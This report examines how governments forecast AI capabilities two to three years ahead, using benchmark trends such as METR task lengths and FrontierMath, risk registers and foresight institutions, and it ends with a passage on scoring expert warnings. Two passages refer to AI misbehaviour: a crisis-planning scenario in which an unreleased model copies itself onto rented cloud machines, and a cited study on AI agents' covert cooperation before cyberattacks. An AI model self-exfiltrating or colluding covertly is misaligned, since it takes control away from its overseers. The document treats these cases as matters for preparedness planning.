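# How governments anticipate AI capabilities two to three years ahead

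## Why governments look two to three years ahead

Government foresight on artificial intelligence (AI) is organised work to anticipate what AI systems may be able to do in the coming years, so as to improve decisions that ministers and officials have to make now. Science offices, security departments, AI testing institutes and parliamentary committees do this work, usually with help from academics and think tanks. They publish some of it and keep the rest classified. They mostly study capability, meaning what an AI system can do when tested. How many people use the system, and how that use affects jobs or crime, are separate questions that tend to be answered later.

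Laws, budgets and emergency plans take years to prepare, while AI capabilities change within months, so a government that waits for a capability to appear before it prepares will be late. But there is very little evidence on which to base plans for a date as distant as 2045. Much of the practical interest is therefore in the next two to three years.

### How quickly a measurement goes out of date

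Results on one mathematics test give an idea of how fast AI is improving. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, added a top level of 50 problems, Tier 4, to FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The best system at launch solved about 5% of Tier 4. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported both figures that month in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the later one, rounded to 98%.

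An official publishing a yearly report in July 2025 could have written that the best systems solved about one in twenty of these problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro then reached a record 38%. Both results came before the next edition would have been due, so readers still relying on the report would have underestimated the best score by a factor of seven.

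The first and last scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes made on 12 June 2026, when Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. These changes explain little of the rise. Epoch scores models on a private set, which had 48 problems. If all the changes fell in that set, 41 problems remained, 29 of them with their original wording. Getting 40 of the 41 right gives 97.6%, so Astra must have solved at least 28 unaltered problems. In July 2025 the best system had solved two or three problems.

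Another worry is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% on those it had, so advance access does not seem to explain that model's score. More generous test conditions probably helped somewhat, since in November 2025 Epoch let models process ten times as much text on each problem.

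### The basic terms

Foresight means any work on possible futures that serves a present decision, such as the AI scenarios for 2030 that the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published in 2026. The planning horizon is how far into the future a piece of foresight extends. The lead time is how long a measure takes to work after a government decides on it.

A forecast is narrower. It states what will happen by a certain date, ideally with a probability, so that it can be scored afterwards. For example, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, bet on the highest Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. At one point they gave a 57% chance to a score between 60% and 80%, and only a 4% chance to 90% or more. The top score did reach 90% or more, so the traders guessed too low even though they follow AI closely and expected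 a steep rise.

A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, which planners use to test a plan without claiming that the future will turn out that way. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased AI model copies itself from its developer's computers onto rented cloud machines. Planners can ask who would detect this today, which agency would be in charge and what legal power would let officials shut the machines down, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

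Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of change whose importance is still unclear. One such sign at the start of 2025 was the "reasoning model", a system trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) recall in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that these models were then a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, millions of people used them every day. A good scan in January would have put them on a watch list without having to predict such wide use.

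Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The standard example in AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, collects estimates of when it will arrive. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but the RAND team found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and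 with the same data, still disagree widely.

They advise using forecasts under these conditions much as defence planners use scenarios. Military staffs prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and its consequences would be severe.

### Short horizons, long horizons and slow laws

Governments already have routines for looking ahead, but most do not fit AI well. The UK's main one is the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified ranking of dangers by likelihood and impact, with a public version called the National Risk Register. Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. They rely on sources from 2018 and 2021, and the government has since changed part of the rule. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *About the National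 Risk Register*, in 2023 the government began to assess non-malicious risks, such as accidents and floods, over five years, but kept two years for malicious ones. The split still applied in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A cyber attack carried out with AI is malicious, so it falls under the two-year limit.

The government's reason for the shorter window is that malicious threats change much more quickly. A short window is sensible if the aim is a likelihood estimate that officials can defend, but it is a poor guide to preparation, because training investigators or replacing old software takes just as long when threats change faster. Sir Patrick Vallance, the UK's former chief scientific adviser, objected that "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer", according to a member of the House of Lords who quoted him in a January 2023 debate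 (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

The UK government classes AI itself as a chronic risk, a slow and continuing pressure like climate change, and covers it with 25 others in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis*. Officials responsible for a risk in the main assessment must also show how chronic risks could make it worse. Mengesha and colleagues object that this treatment leaves no proper place for sudden AI emergencies. They have a point. The 2026 guide discusses how AI worsens a familiar kind of event by making cyber attacks faster and cheaper, but a model escaping its developer's control is a different kind of event.

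Classic futures work, at the other extreme, looks ten or twenty years ahead, sometimes further. An early version of the same risk assessment had a 20-year horizon, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*. A later UK government project, *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050*, looked to mid-century before officials paused it. Such horizons suit planning for ageing populations, coastlines and power stations. For AI, nearly all the dates that experts disagree about fall before 2050, so a study with that horizon gives a minister little help in deciding what to buy or enact this year.

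Lawmaking can take years. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and its duties have started to apply in stages since.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach political agreement | 32 |
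| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models start to apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Duty to report serious incidents starts to apply | 63 |

The Commission's 2021 text sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, and after ChatGPT appeared they became one of the most disputed parts of the law. A two-year horizon from April 2021 would have reached only to April 2023, about 16 months before the law came into force. A longer horizon would not have let the drafters predict ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, in 2020, and they could reasonably have tested the draft against a scenario in which such models spread widely by 2023.

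Governments can often fund a testing team, write guidance or amend existing rules within two or three years. Looking that far ahead matches the lead time for these measures, and current trends still give some indication of what AI will be able to do by then. New primary legislation takes longer, so drafters need to look further ahead or let regulators change the details later.

Elected governments also have reasons to avoid the question. In evidence to the UK House of Lords committee that produced *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter and Dr Alexandra Freeman noted that any one major risk is unlikely to strike during a single government's term. Ministers who prepare for it will probably see no return, and voters may think they wasted the money.

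### What annual reports do well, and where they fall short

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most ambitious public attempt to keep governments informed. World leaders asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The experts had full control of the content, which reviews evidence but does not recommend policies.

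A document like this has several advantages over one produced faster. Outside reviewers have time to find mistakes, and governments that disagree about what to do can at least start from the same facts. Because the text is public, a member of parliament can cite it a year later and ask a minister what the government did about it. Bengio and colleagues observe that abilities which would have seemed startling a year earlier soon become footnotes in product updates, which makes it hard to judge the rate of change. A dated document gives readers a baseline for seeing how much has changed.

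The weakness is the gap between editions. In October 2025 the team issued a shorter "Key Update", and Bengio wrote in its foreword that AI was moving too fast for one publication a year. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from early 2024 answered less than 5% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly, while the best models of August 2025 answered about 26%. The exam consists of expert-level questions from more than 100 fields. The report also cites a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, by which the longest tasks an AI system could complete about half the time grew in a year from those that take a skilled person 18 minutes to those that take more than two hours.

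Other findings changed much less. The same update found that AI had changed overall employment and wages very little, and that success rates on realistic workplace tasks remained low. Test scores go out of date fastest, so a yearly report is more reliable on adoption and jobs than on what the newest model can do.

A second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). The updates shortened the wait, but unevenly. Readers had nothing new for about nine months after the first edition, then received two updates and a full second edition within four months.

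Sarma and colleagues at RAND argue that if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions, so governments should track many indicators in real time. They do not endorse any particular date for AGI. Their argument also addresses only part of the problem, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a government needs 24 months to fund, staff and train a unit for AI emergencies, and the capability that calls for the unit will arrive in July 2028. The government then has to decide by July 2026. If public assessments come out every February, the minister's newest one will be five months old by then. With monthly updates, it would be at most one month old. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept growing nearly sevenfold a year, as it did up to the autumn of 2025, it would slightly more than double in five months but grow more than fortyfold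 over the 24 months of preparation. Faster reporting therefore removes only the smaller error. The minister still needs foresight to get an account of 2028, because both the annual report and the monthly updates describe 2026.

Private briefings address complaints about speed, but outsiders cannot check the work behind them. Officials at a testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute can brief a minister within days on a model that no company has released, and they can include information that should not be public, such as details of an unpatched software flaw. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems and chose not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the framework's tests are any good.

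The 2021 Lords committee concluded that secrecy, inconsistent outside challenge and short-term thinking were hampering the UK's management of risk. It relied on witness testimony and did not systematically compare open and closed assessments, so its finding is only suggestive. The UK government later moved in the direction the committee wanted. Since 2023, its public risk register has matched the classified assessment except for a small number of sensitive items. A similar approach would suit AI, with a private briefing when speed matters and a public version soon after so that experts outside government can find errors.

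### The order of the work

A department usually starts the process of looking two to three years ahead by commissioning a team, naming the decision it faces and the date by which it needs help. The team then takes evidence from experts and from tests of current systems. Where the experts cannot agree, the team builds a few scenarios around the disagreement. Ministers and officials practise making decisions in those scenarios, and analysts test policies against each one to see where the policies fail. Someone must then keep monitoring the technology and have the authority to reopen the plan when the evidence changes.

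## Choosing who does the work, for which decision and to what date

A department that wants to look two to three years ahead must first choose who will do the work. That choice affects who reads the result, what secret evidence the team can see, and how freely it can tell a minister that a plan looks weak. For AI, governments have used science advisers, committees set up by law, permanent foresight units, international bodies and political task forces.

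### The possible hosts

The UK gave the job to GO-Science, the office of its chief scientific adviser. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which GO-Science wrote with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the second edition of a set of five scenarios. In the foreword, the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that she wants all of government to use it as a shared baseline. Without one, the health department could plan for slow progress in AI while the finance ministry planned for fast progress, and they might not notice until their budgets clashed. The document is explicitly not a statement of policy, so it could describe futures in which current policy fails. AISI's involvement helps because its staff test advanced models themselves and do not have to rely on what companies publish.

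This kind of office can be slow. GO-Science developed its first scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, at least 15 months later. It also serves every department, so it kept the new scenarios broad and encouraged policy teams to work out the implications for their own fields. Its foresight team offers to help, but a science office usually cannot make a department accept.

The US Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law on defence policy, to assign the work to people who control money and troops. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, who is the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who is the country's second-ranking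 military officer, chair it together. The other members include the deputy heads of the military services and the officials in charge of procurement, research, intelligence and finance. The committee must meet at least once every three months.

Congress asked the committee to analyse where AI is heading "across multiple time horizons", to assess how adversaries may use it, and to write a policy for systems more advanced than today's, up to and including AGI. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon may add a classified annex but must publish the rest.

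The committee looks like a strong host for this work because its members can start programmes that a science adviser could only recommend, but it may have little capacity to do it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. They warn that its busy members may delegate the work to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later. The committee may also meet only three or four times before the report is due.

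Senator Mike Rounds had proposed the body in July 2025, in a bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) that called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and set the same deadline of 1 April 2026. That would have left eight months to set it up, which was already tight. The defence act became law only on 18 December, which left 15 weeks.

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues knew of no public material showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. As of early December, less than two months before the report is due, there still appears to be no public record of a meeting. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the committee may be working without public notice.

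The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer sits on the committee by law. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the officer's office became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Outsiders now find the office harder to follow, and its website names only two of its leaders.

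Understaffing is a realistic worry. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A committee that has to borrow staff from offices like that one will probably get few.

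The committee is also temporary. Its authority ends on 31 December 2027, so if it describes the world of 2029, nobody will have a legal duty to update the description. Basumallik and colleagues note that the members have no set task for the 11 months after the report, and suggest that Congress use letters, hearings and briefings to keep them working. In June 2026 a member of the House proposed an amendment to add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the Pentagon's AI activities, which could let work on the subject continue for longer (U.S. House, 2026).

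A standing foresight unit does not disband when a project ends, so it keeps its methods and contacts and can return to a question when the evidence changes. Policy Horizons Canada, for example, is part of the federal employment department and has permanent staff who study many kinds of change besides AI. But the staff of such units usually reach ministers through several layers of officials. They are also generalists who do not test AI models, so they depend on others for the technical evidence.

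International bodies draw on a wider range of experts, and their member countries share the cost. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, can compare policies across countries. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. For a small country with no testing institute, that report may be the best evidence available. But no international panel knows when a particular country's budget closes or how long its procurement takes, and governments are reluctant to share secrets with one. A yearly report also leaves gaps between editions, as the *International AI Safety Report* does.

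The US Super Intelligence Force is a political task force that the White House launched in October 2026. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that its job is to carry out an accord between the White House and six leading AI developers. Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. A task force like this has the president's attention and can see intelligence that a public panel cannot. Its weakness as a place to do forecasting is its closeness to the companies. Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A force that depends on six developers to carry out an accord will find it awkward to publish a scenario in which one of them loses control of a model. It would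 also need separate staff to look ahead, because its mandate is to carry out an agreement.

| Host | Access to decision-makers | Independence | Secret evidence | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science adviser's office (GO-Science) | Good, through the chief adviser | Fairly high | Some, through AISI | Editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Committee set up by law (Pentagon) | Very good, since members are decision-makers | Low | Yes | Quarterly, until the end of 2027 |
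| Standing unit (Policy Horizons Canada) | Usually indirect | Fairly high | Little | Continuous |
| International body (OECD, UN panel) | Through member governments | High for the individual experts | Very little | Yearly for the UN panel |
| Political task force (Super Intelligence Force) | Direct | Low | Yes | Depends on the president |

For a question two to three years ahead, the department making the decision should normally lead the work, because only its officials know the budget dates and lead times. It can use background scenarios from a science office and technical evidence from a testing institute. Someone outside the department should then review the result, since officials who have already promised a programme have a reason to favour scenarios in which it works.

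A small team can now cover more material. Sarma and colleagues had AI models write most of the first draft of their report on AGI forecasts between October and December 2025. The four authors then checked and revised it, correcting wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. A department with two analysts could work the same way, but it would need to set aside time for checking.

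### Writing the question

In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks sent the Secretary of Defense a letter with questions for the new Pentagon committee. His office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reproduces the letter. Banks asked how well the US can predict the capabilities of China's most advanced systems before their release, and how it would detect a secret data centre. He suggested possible signs of such a centre to track, such as power use, cooling and chip shipments.

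These questions are useful because analysts can make progress on each of them. Banks also asked that the answers inform the department's strategy and investments. But the letter does not name a decision or a date, so an analyst cannot tell whether a rough answer in three months would be more useful than a careful one in a year, or how accurate the answer needs to be.

A good commissioning question names the decision, the date of the decision, the lead time of the measure and the capabilities that would change the choice. Suppose that a health ministry has many hospitals running on old software. In its June 2027 budget it must choose between replacing the software and paying for cheaper monitoring. Replacement takes 24 months. In December 2026 the minister could write:

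> In June 2027 we will choose between replacing old hospital software and monitoring it. Replacement would start protecting hospitals in June 2029. By then, could criminals have AI systems that break into this software without expert help? What could we learn before June 2027 that would change our choice?

The planning horizon follows from the question. The decision is six months away and the new software will take another 24 months to work, so the team has to look 30 months ahead. Many commissions make the mistake of picking a round year first and looking for a use afterwards. GO-Science chose 2030, which is sensible for a document that serves every department, but the document describes outcomes by 2030 and not the models expected in each year before then. The hospital team would have to work out how much of each scenario could be true by mid-2029.

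The question should also say who would have the capability. If only a few companies can run a model that breaks into old software, and they guard it well, hospitals are much safer than if anybody can download it.

### Why "when will AGI arrive?" is a poor question

Ministers often ask when AGI will arrive, but the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. The survey of AI researchers that produced the median of 2047 also asked about the full automation of labour, for which Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2116. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap.

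The RAND team separates three stages that talk of "arrival" tends to mix up:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** companies have put the ability into widely used products or ways of working, but society has not yet changed much.
- **Effect on society:** the ability begins to change productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states by a measurable amount.

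Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast its effects. So one expert can predict AGI by 2030 while another predicts no large effect on jobs until 2045, and both can be right.

The gaps between stages vary widely. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Software spreads faster than factory equipment, so AI will probably be deployed faster than electricity was. Electrification may be a better guide to the timing of effects on work, because firms still have to reorganise before they benefit from a new tool. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that very capable AI systems could speed up their own deployment.

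Different ministries should plan around different stages. The hospital team has to watch capability, because a criminal group needs only one working tool and can do harm with it before most people have heard of it. If the team waited for a rise in successful attacks, the new software would arrive 24 months after the rise. An employment ministry can often wait for data on vacancies and wages, and would waste money by retraining people for a shift that employers had not begun. But it can wait only if its programmes start quickly. If a retraining scheme takes three years to set up, waiting for the data would make it too late, as with the hospital software.

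A date for AGI would not settle either choice. A system could be dangerous if hackers used it and still fail at most office work, so the hospitals may be at risk long before AGI exists by any definition. A date also wouldn't help the ministry predict the effects of its own action. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues suggest conditional questions, such as how a risk would differ between two investment plans. They also cite exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

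The one good use of asking when AGI will arrive is to bring out disagreements that affect the plan. If a minister believes that AGI is two years away, a five-year programme makes little sense, and it is better for officials to have that argument openly at the start. They should then ask whether AI will have a particular ability by a particular date.

### Projecting the length of tasks

To answer the hospital question, a team needs some idea of what AI systems will be able to do in June 2029. The most common starting point is METR's measure of task length, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on software tasks and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success on tasks to how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the collection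 has more than a hundred tasks, and the headline figure is the task length at which the system's chance of success is 50%.

GO-Science cites a task length of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every 3.1 months. At that rate, the length would reach about 2,700 hours after another 24 months, and about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work, after 36 months.

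Those numbers are a poor basis for planning, because a trend through two points depends too much on where it starts. Here the starting point makes the growth look faster than it was. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings since March 2024 were in that easier range.

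Longer runs of data are a better source for a slow and a fast rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's older estimate was one doubling every seven months, and that more recent growth was about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The essay forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had gained a lot by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and that this gain would shrink once such training took a large share of the total. This argument was a serious reason to consider the slow rate as well as the fast one.

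If the length is 12 hours at the start and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 12 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours. With seven months for the slow rate and four for the fast one, this gives:

| Doubling time | After 24 months (February 2028) | After 36 months (February 2029) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 129 hours, about 3 working weeks | 424 hours, about 11 working weeks |
| 4 months | 768 hours, about 19 working weeks | 6,144 hours, about 3 working years |

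The fast figure is six times the slow one after 24 months and more than 14 times after 36. A planner should not average them, because the two cases call for different policies and the average would describe neither. A system that can do three weeks of work by itself still needs somebody to plan a project and put its parts together, while one that can do three years of work could perhaps take over the project.

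The planner can instead calculate when the task length will reach the level that affects the decision. Suppose that breaking into old hospital software takes a skilled attacker a working month, or 160 hours. AI systems reach that length in about May 2027 on the fast path and about April 2028 on the slow path. Both dates fall well before June 2029, when the new software would be ready. On these assumptions, the ministry should replace the software whichever rate is right.

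If the job takes a working year of 2,000 hours, the fast path reaches that length in the summer of 2028 and the slow path in mid-2030. June 2029 falls between those dates, so in this case the rate matters a great deal. The ministry might replace the software in the most exposed hospitals first and decide about the rest when it has more data.

METR's newest figures favour the fast path so far. It published them on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the results from the news site The Information: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Astra was in use by September 2026, seven months after the release of the model behind the 12-hour figure.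 In seven months, the slow path goes from 12 hours to 24, and the fast path goes from 12 to 40, which is a working week. The match is only approximate, because METR has added much longer tasks to its collection and "about a week" is a rough figure.

Forecasters have also guessed too low this year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January 2026 forecast for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. METR measured about 12 hours within weeks, and the November figure is roughly 40 hours.

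If a team restarted the calculation from 40 hours in September 2026, using a doubling time of 3.6 months as the fast rate, systems would reach a working month between April and November 2027 and a working year between May 2028 and December 2029. The advice about the hospitals would stay the same in both cases.

### How much weight the projection can bear

The projection's starting point is less certain than it looks. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. The collection had too few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those take humans rather than measuring it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approached the top of the test. Correcting a modelling mistake had just lowered METR's figures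 for recent models by up to 20%.

A wrong starting point distorts a forecast less than a wrong growth rate does. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that plausible errors in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size, 1.2 doublings, moves every date on the fast path by about five months and every date on the slow path by about eight, however far ahead the team looks. In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a 10% change could lower the fast path's 768 hours to about 530 or raise it to about 1,220, and that range widens with each further month.

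The choice of success rate also matters. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose task length is about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 70 minutes at 80%. If a logistic curve, the S-shaped kind METR uses, passes through both points, the model should also complete about a third of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. A ministry that wants to hand casework to an AI system should use the task length at a success rate of 80% or higher, because it has to answer for each mistake. A ministry worried about hackers should use a success rate of 50% or lower, because an attacker can often try again.

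GO-Science warns that the measure behind its numbers covers particular tasks at partial reliability and "does not imply equivalent autonomy across real world domains". METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly have results that a computer can check, while much government work has neither. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from the November update that depended on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

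The gap may be very large in ordinary research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a different index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If AI capability on real work grew at the same rate as on the benchmark, it would trail by about 20 months on the fast path and nearly three years on the slow one. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, the delay would be longer.

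A delay like that could change the advice on the hospitals. AI would reach the level needed for a job of one working month in about January 2029 on the fast path and in the spring of 2031 on the slow path, and the June 2029 date falls between the two. The ministry therefore has to judge whether breaking into old software is more like METR's tasks or the research work inside AI companies. METR's tasks are probably the closer match, because an attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked, and AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. The team should still ask a testing institute to try current models on copies of the hospitals' software, which would replace the largest guess in the calculation with a measurement.

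The projection is much less useful to the employment ministry. Its officials need to know how many employers will buy these systems, which tasks they will hand over and whether they will hire fewer people as a result. Officials can't learn any of this from task length, and if they read "three working weeks" as a forecast of job losses, they would be mistaking a capability for an effect on society.

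## Taking and weighing evidence from experts

A trend in task length leaves gaps that a planning team can fill only by asking people. For example, somebody has to judge how closely a hospital's old software resembles the tasks in METR's collection, or how soon employers will trust an AI system with payroll. Governments collect such judgements through public hearings, closed briefings, standing expert groups and surveys. The format affects how frank experts are and whether anyone can later check if they were right.

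### What each format is good for

A public hearing puts a claim on the record under the witness's name. On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists only five senators as present, but anyone can look up what the witnesses predicted. Hearings provide less detail because each senator has only a few minutes for questions and nobody can discuss secrets. The politicians who choose the witnesses also usually know roughly what they will say.

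A public record also doesn't help much if the prediction is vague. At a June 2025 hearing on AI, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, told the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China that the company expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. That date is weeks away, and people could argue for years about whether Clark was right, because they disagree about what counts as transformative.

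Closed briefings suit evidence that is too sensitive to publish. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) only outlined Anthropic's research on the misuse of biology and offered any senator a more detailed private briefing. In private, officials can ask to see the test results and keep asking questions until they understand them. But these briefings often leave no record that anyone could later check for accuracy. Amodei wrote that the officials Anthropic had already briefed all found the results "disquieting", but a reader can't judge from that reaction how strong the results were.

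In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums with three other senators, including Mike Rounds, who later proposed the Pentagon's committee on AGI. More than 150 people from companies, universities, unions and campaign groups took part. The forums were closed to the public and the press, though Schumer's office published written statements from participants. Senators heard from a wider range of people than a hearing allows, and heard them argue with one another. Some senators objected to meeting the heads of the largest technology companies behind closed doors, and the public still cannot read the participants' exchanges.

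A standing group can spend months on a subject and return to it later. The OECD set up its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023, with Russell as one of three chairs. It meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This makes it easier for company employees and government officials to express views that differ from their employers' positions.

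For the group's second meeting, the OECD (2023) surveyed members on 131 items: 43 possible risks from AI, 21 possible benefits and 67 possible solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance, and again for the ability of like-minded governments to act on it. Staff then calculated the variance of the scores to measure how far members disagreed. The variance distinguishes an item that everybody scored near the middle from one with the same average that half the group thought vital and the other half trivial.

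The survey was a good way to choose topics, and the OECD used the results to develop scenarios. It was less useful for a budget decision in 2027. Members had to consider the next 10 to 20 years when judging what governments could do, and some pointed out that the survey included little about how fast AI would develop. Some also found it too long. By June 2024 the list had become 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and the OECD (2024) was drafting a report on the ten most important of each. The group had by then grown to more than 65 people, and several members complained that not everybody could contribute properly at a meeting. They suggested smaller groups on particular topics.

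Repeated surveys of the same people are the best way to see whether experts are changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every few weeks or months, it puts a new set of questions to AI specialists, about 60 people with excellent forecasting records, and 1,400 members of the public. In June 2026 it returned for the first time to a question from its opening round in the summer of 2025, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Asking the same people again allowed the institute to separate a change of opinion from a change in the sample.

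A ministry with six months before its decision can combine these formats. It could survey 30 specialists to find where they disagree, then bring the ones who disagree most into a closed meeting with a testing institute. Publishing a summary afterwards would let outside experts find mistakes.

### Scoring a warning from 2023

Amodei's warning about biology is a useful forecast to examine because its deadline has passed. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to study whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge that an attacker would need but could not find in textbooks or on Google. Amodei told the senators that the systems of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems expected "in 2-3 years", he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would supply "all the missing pieces" unless there were suitable safeguards.

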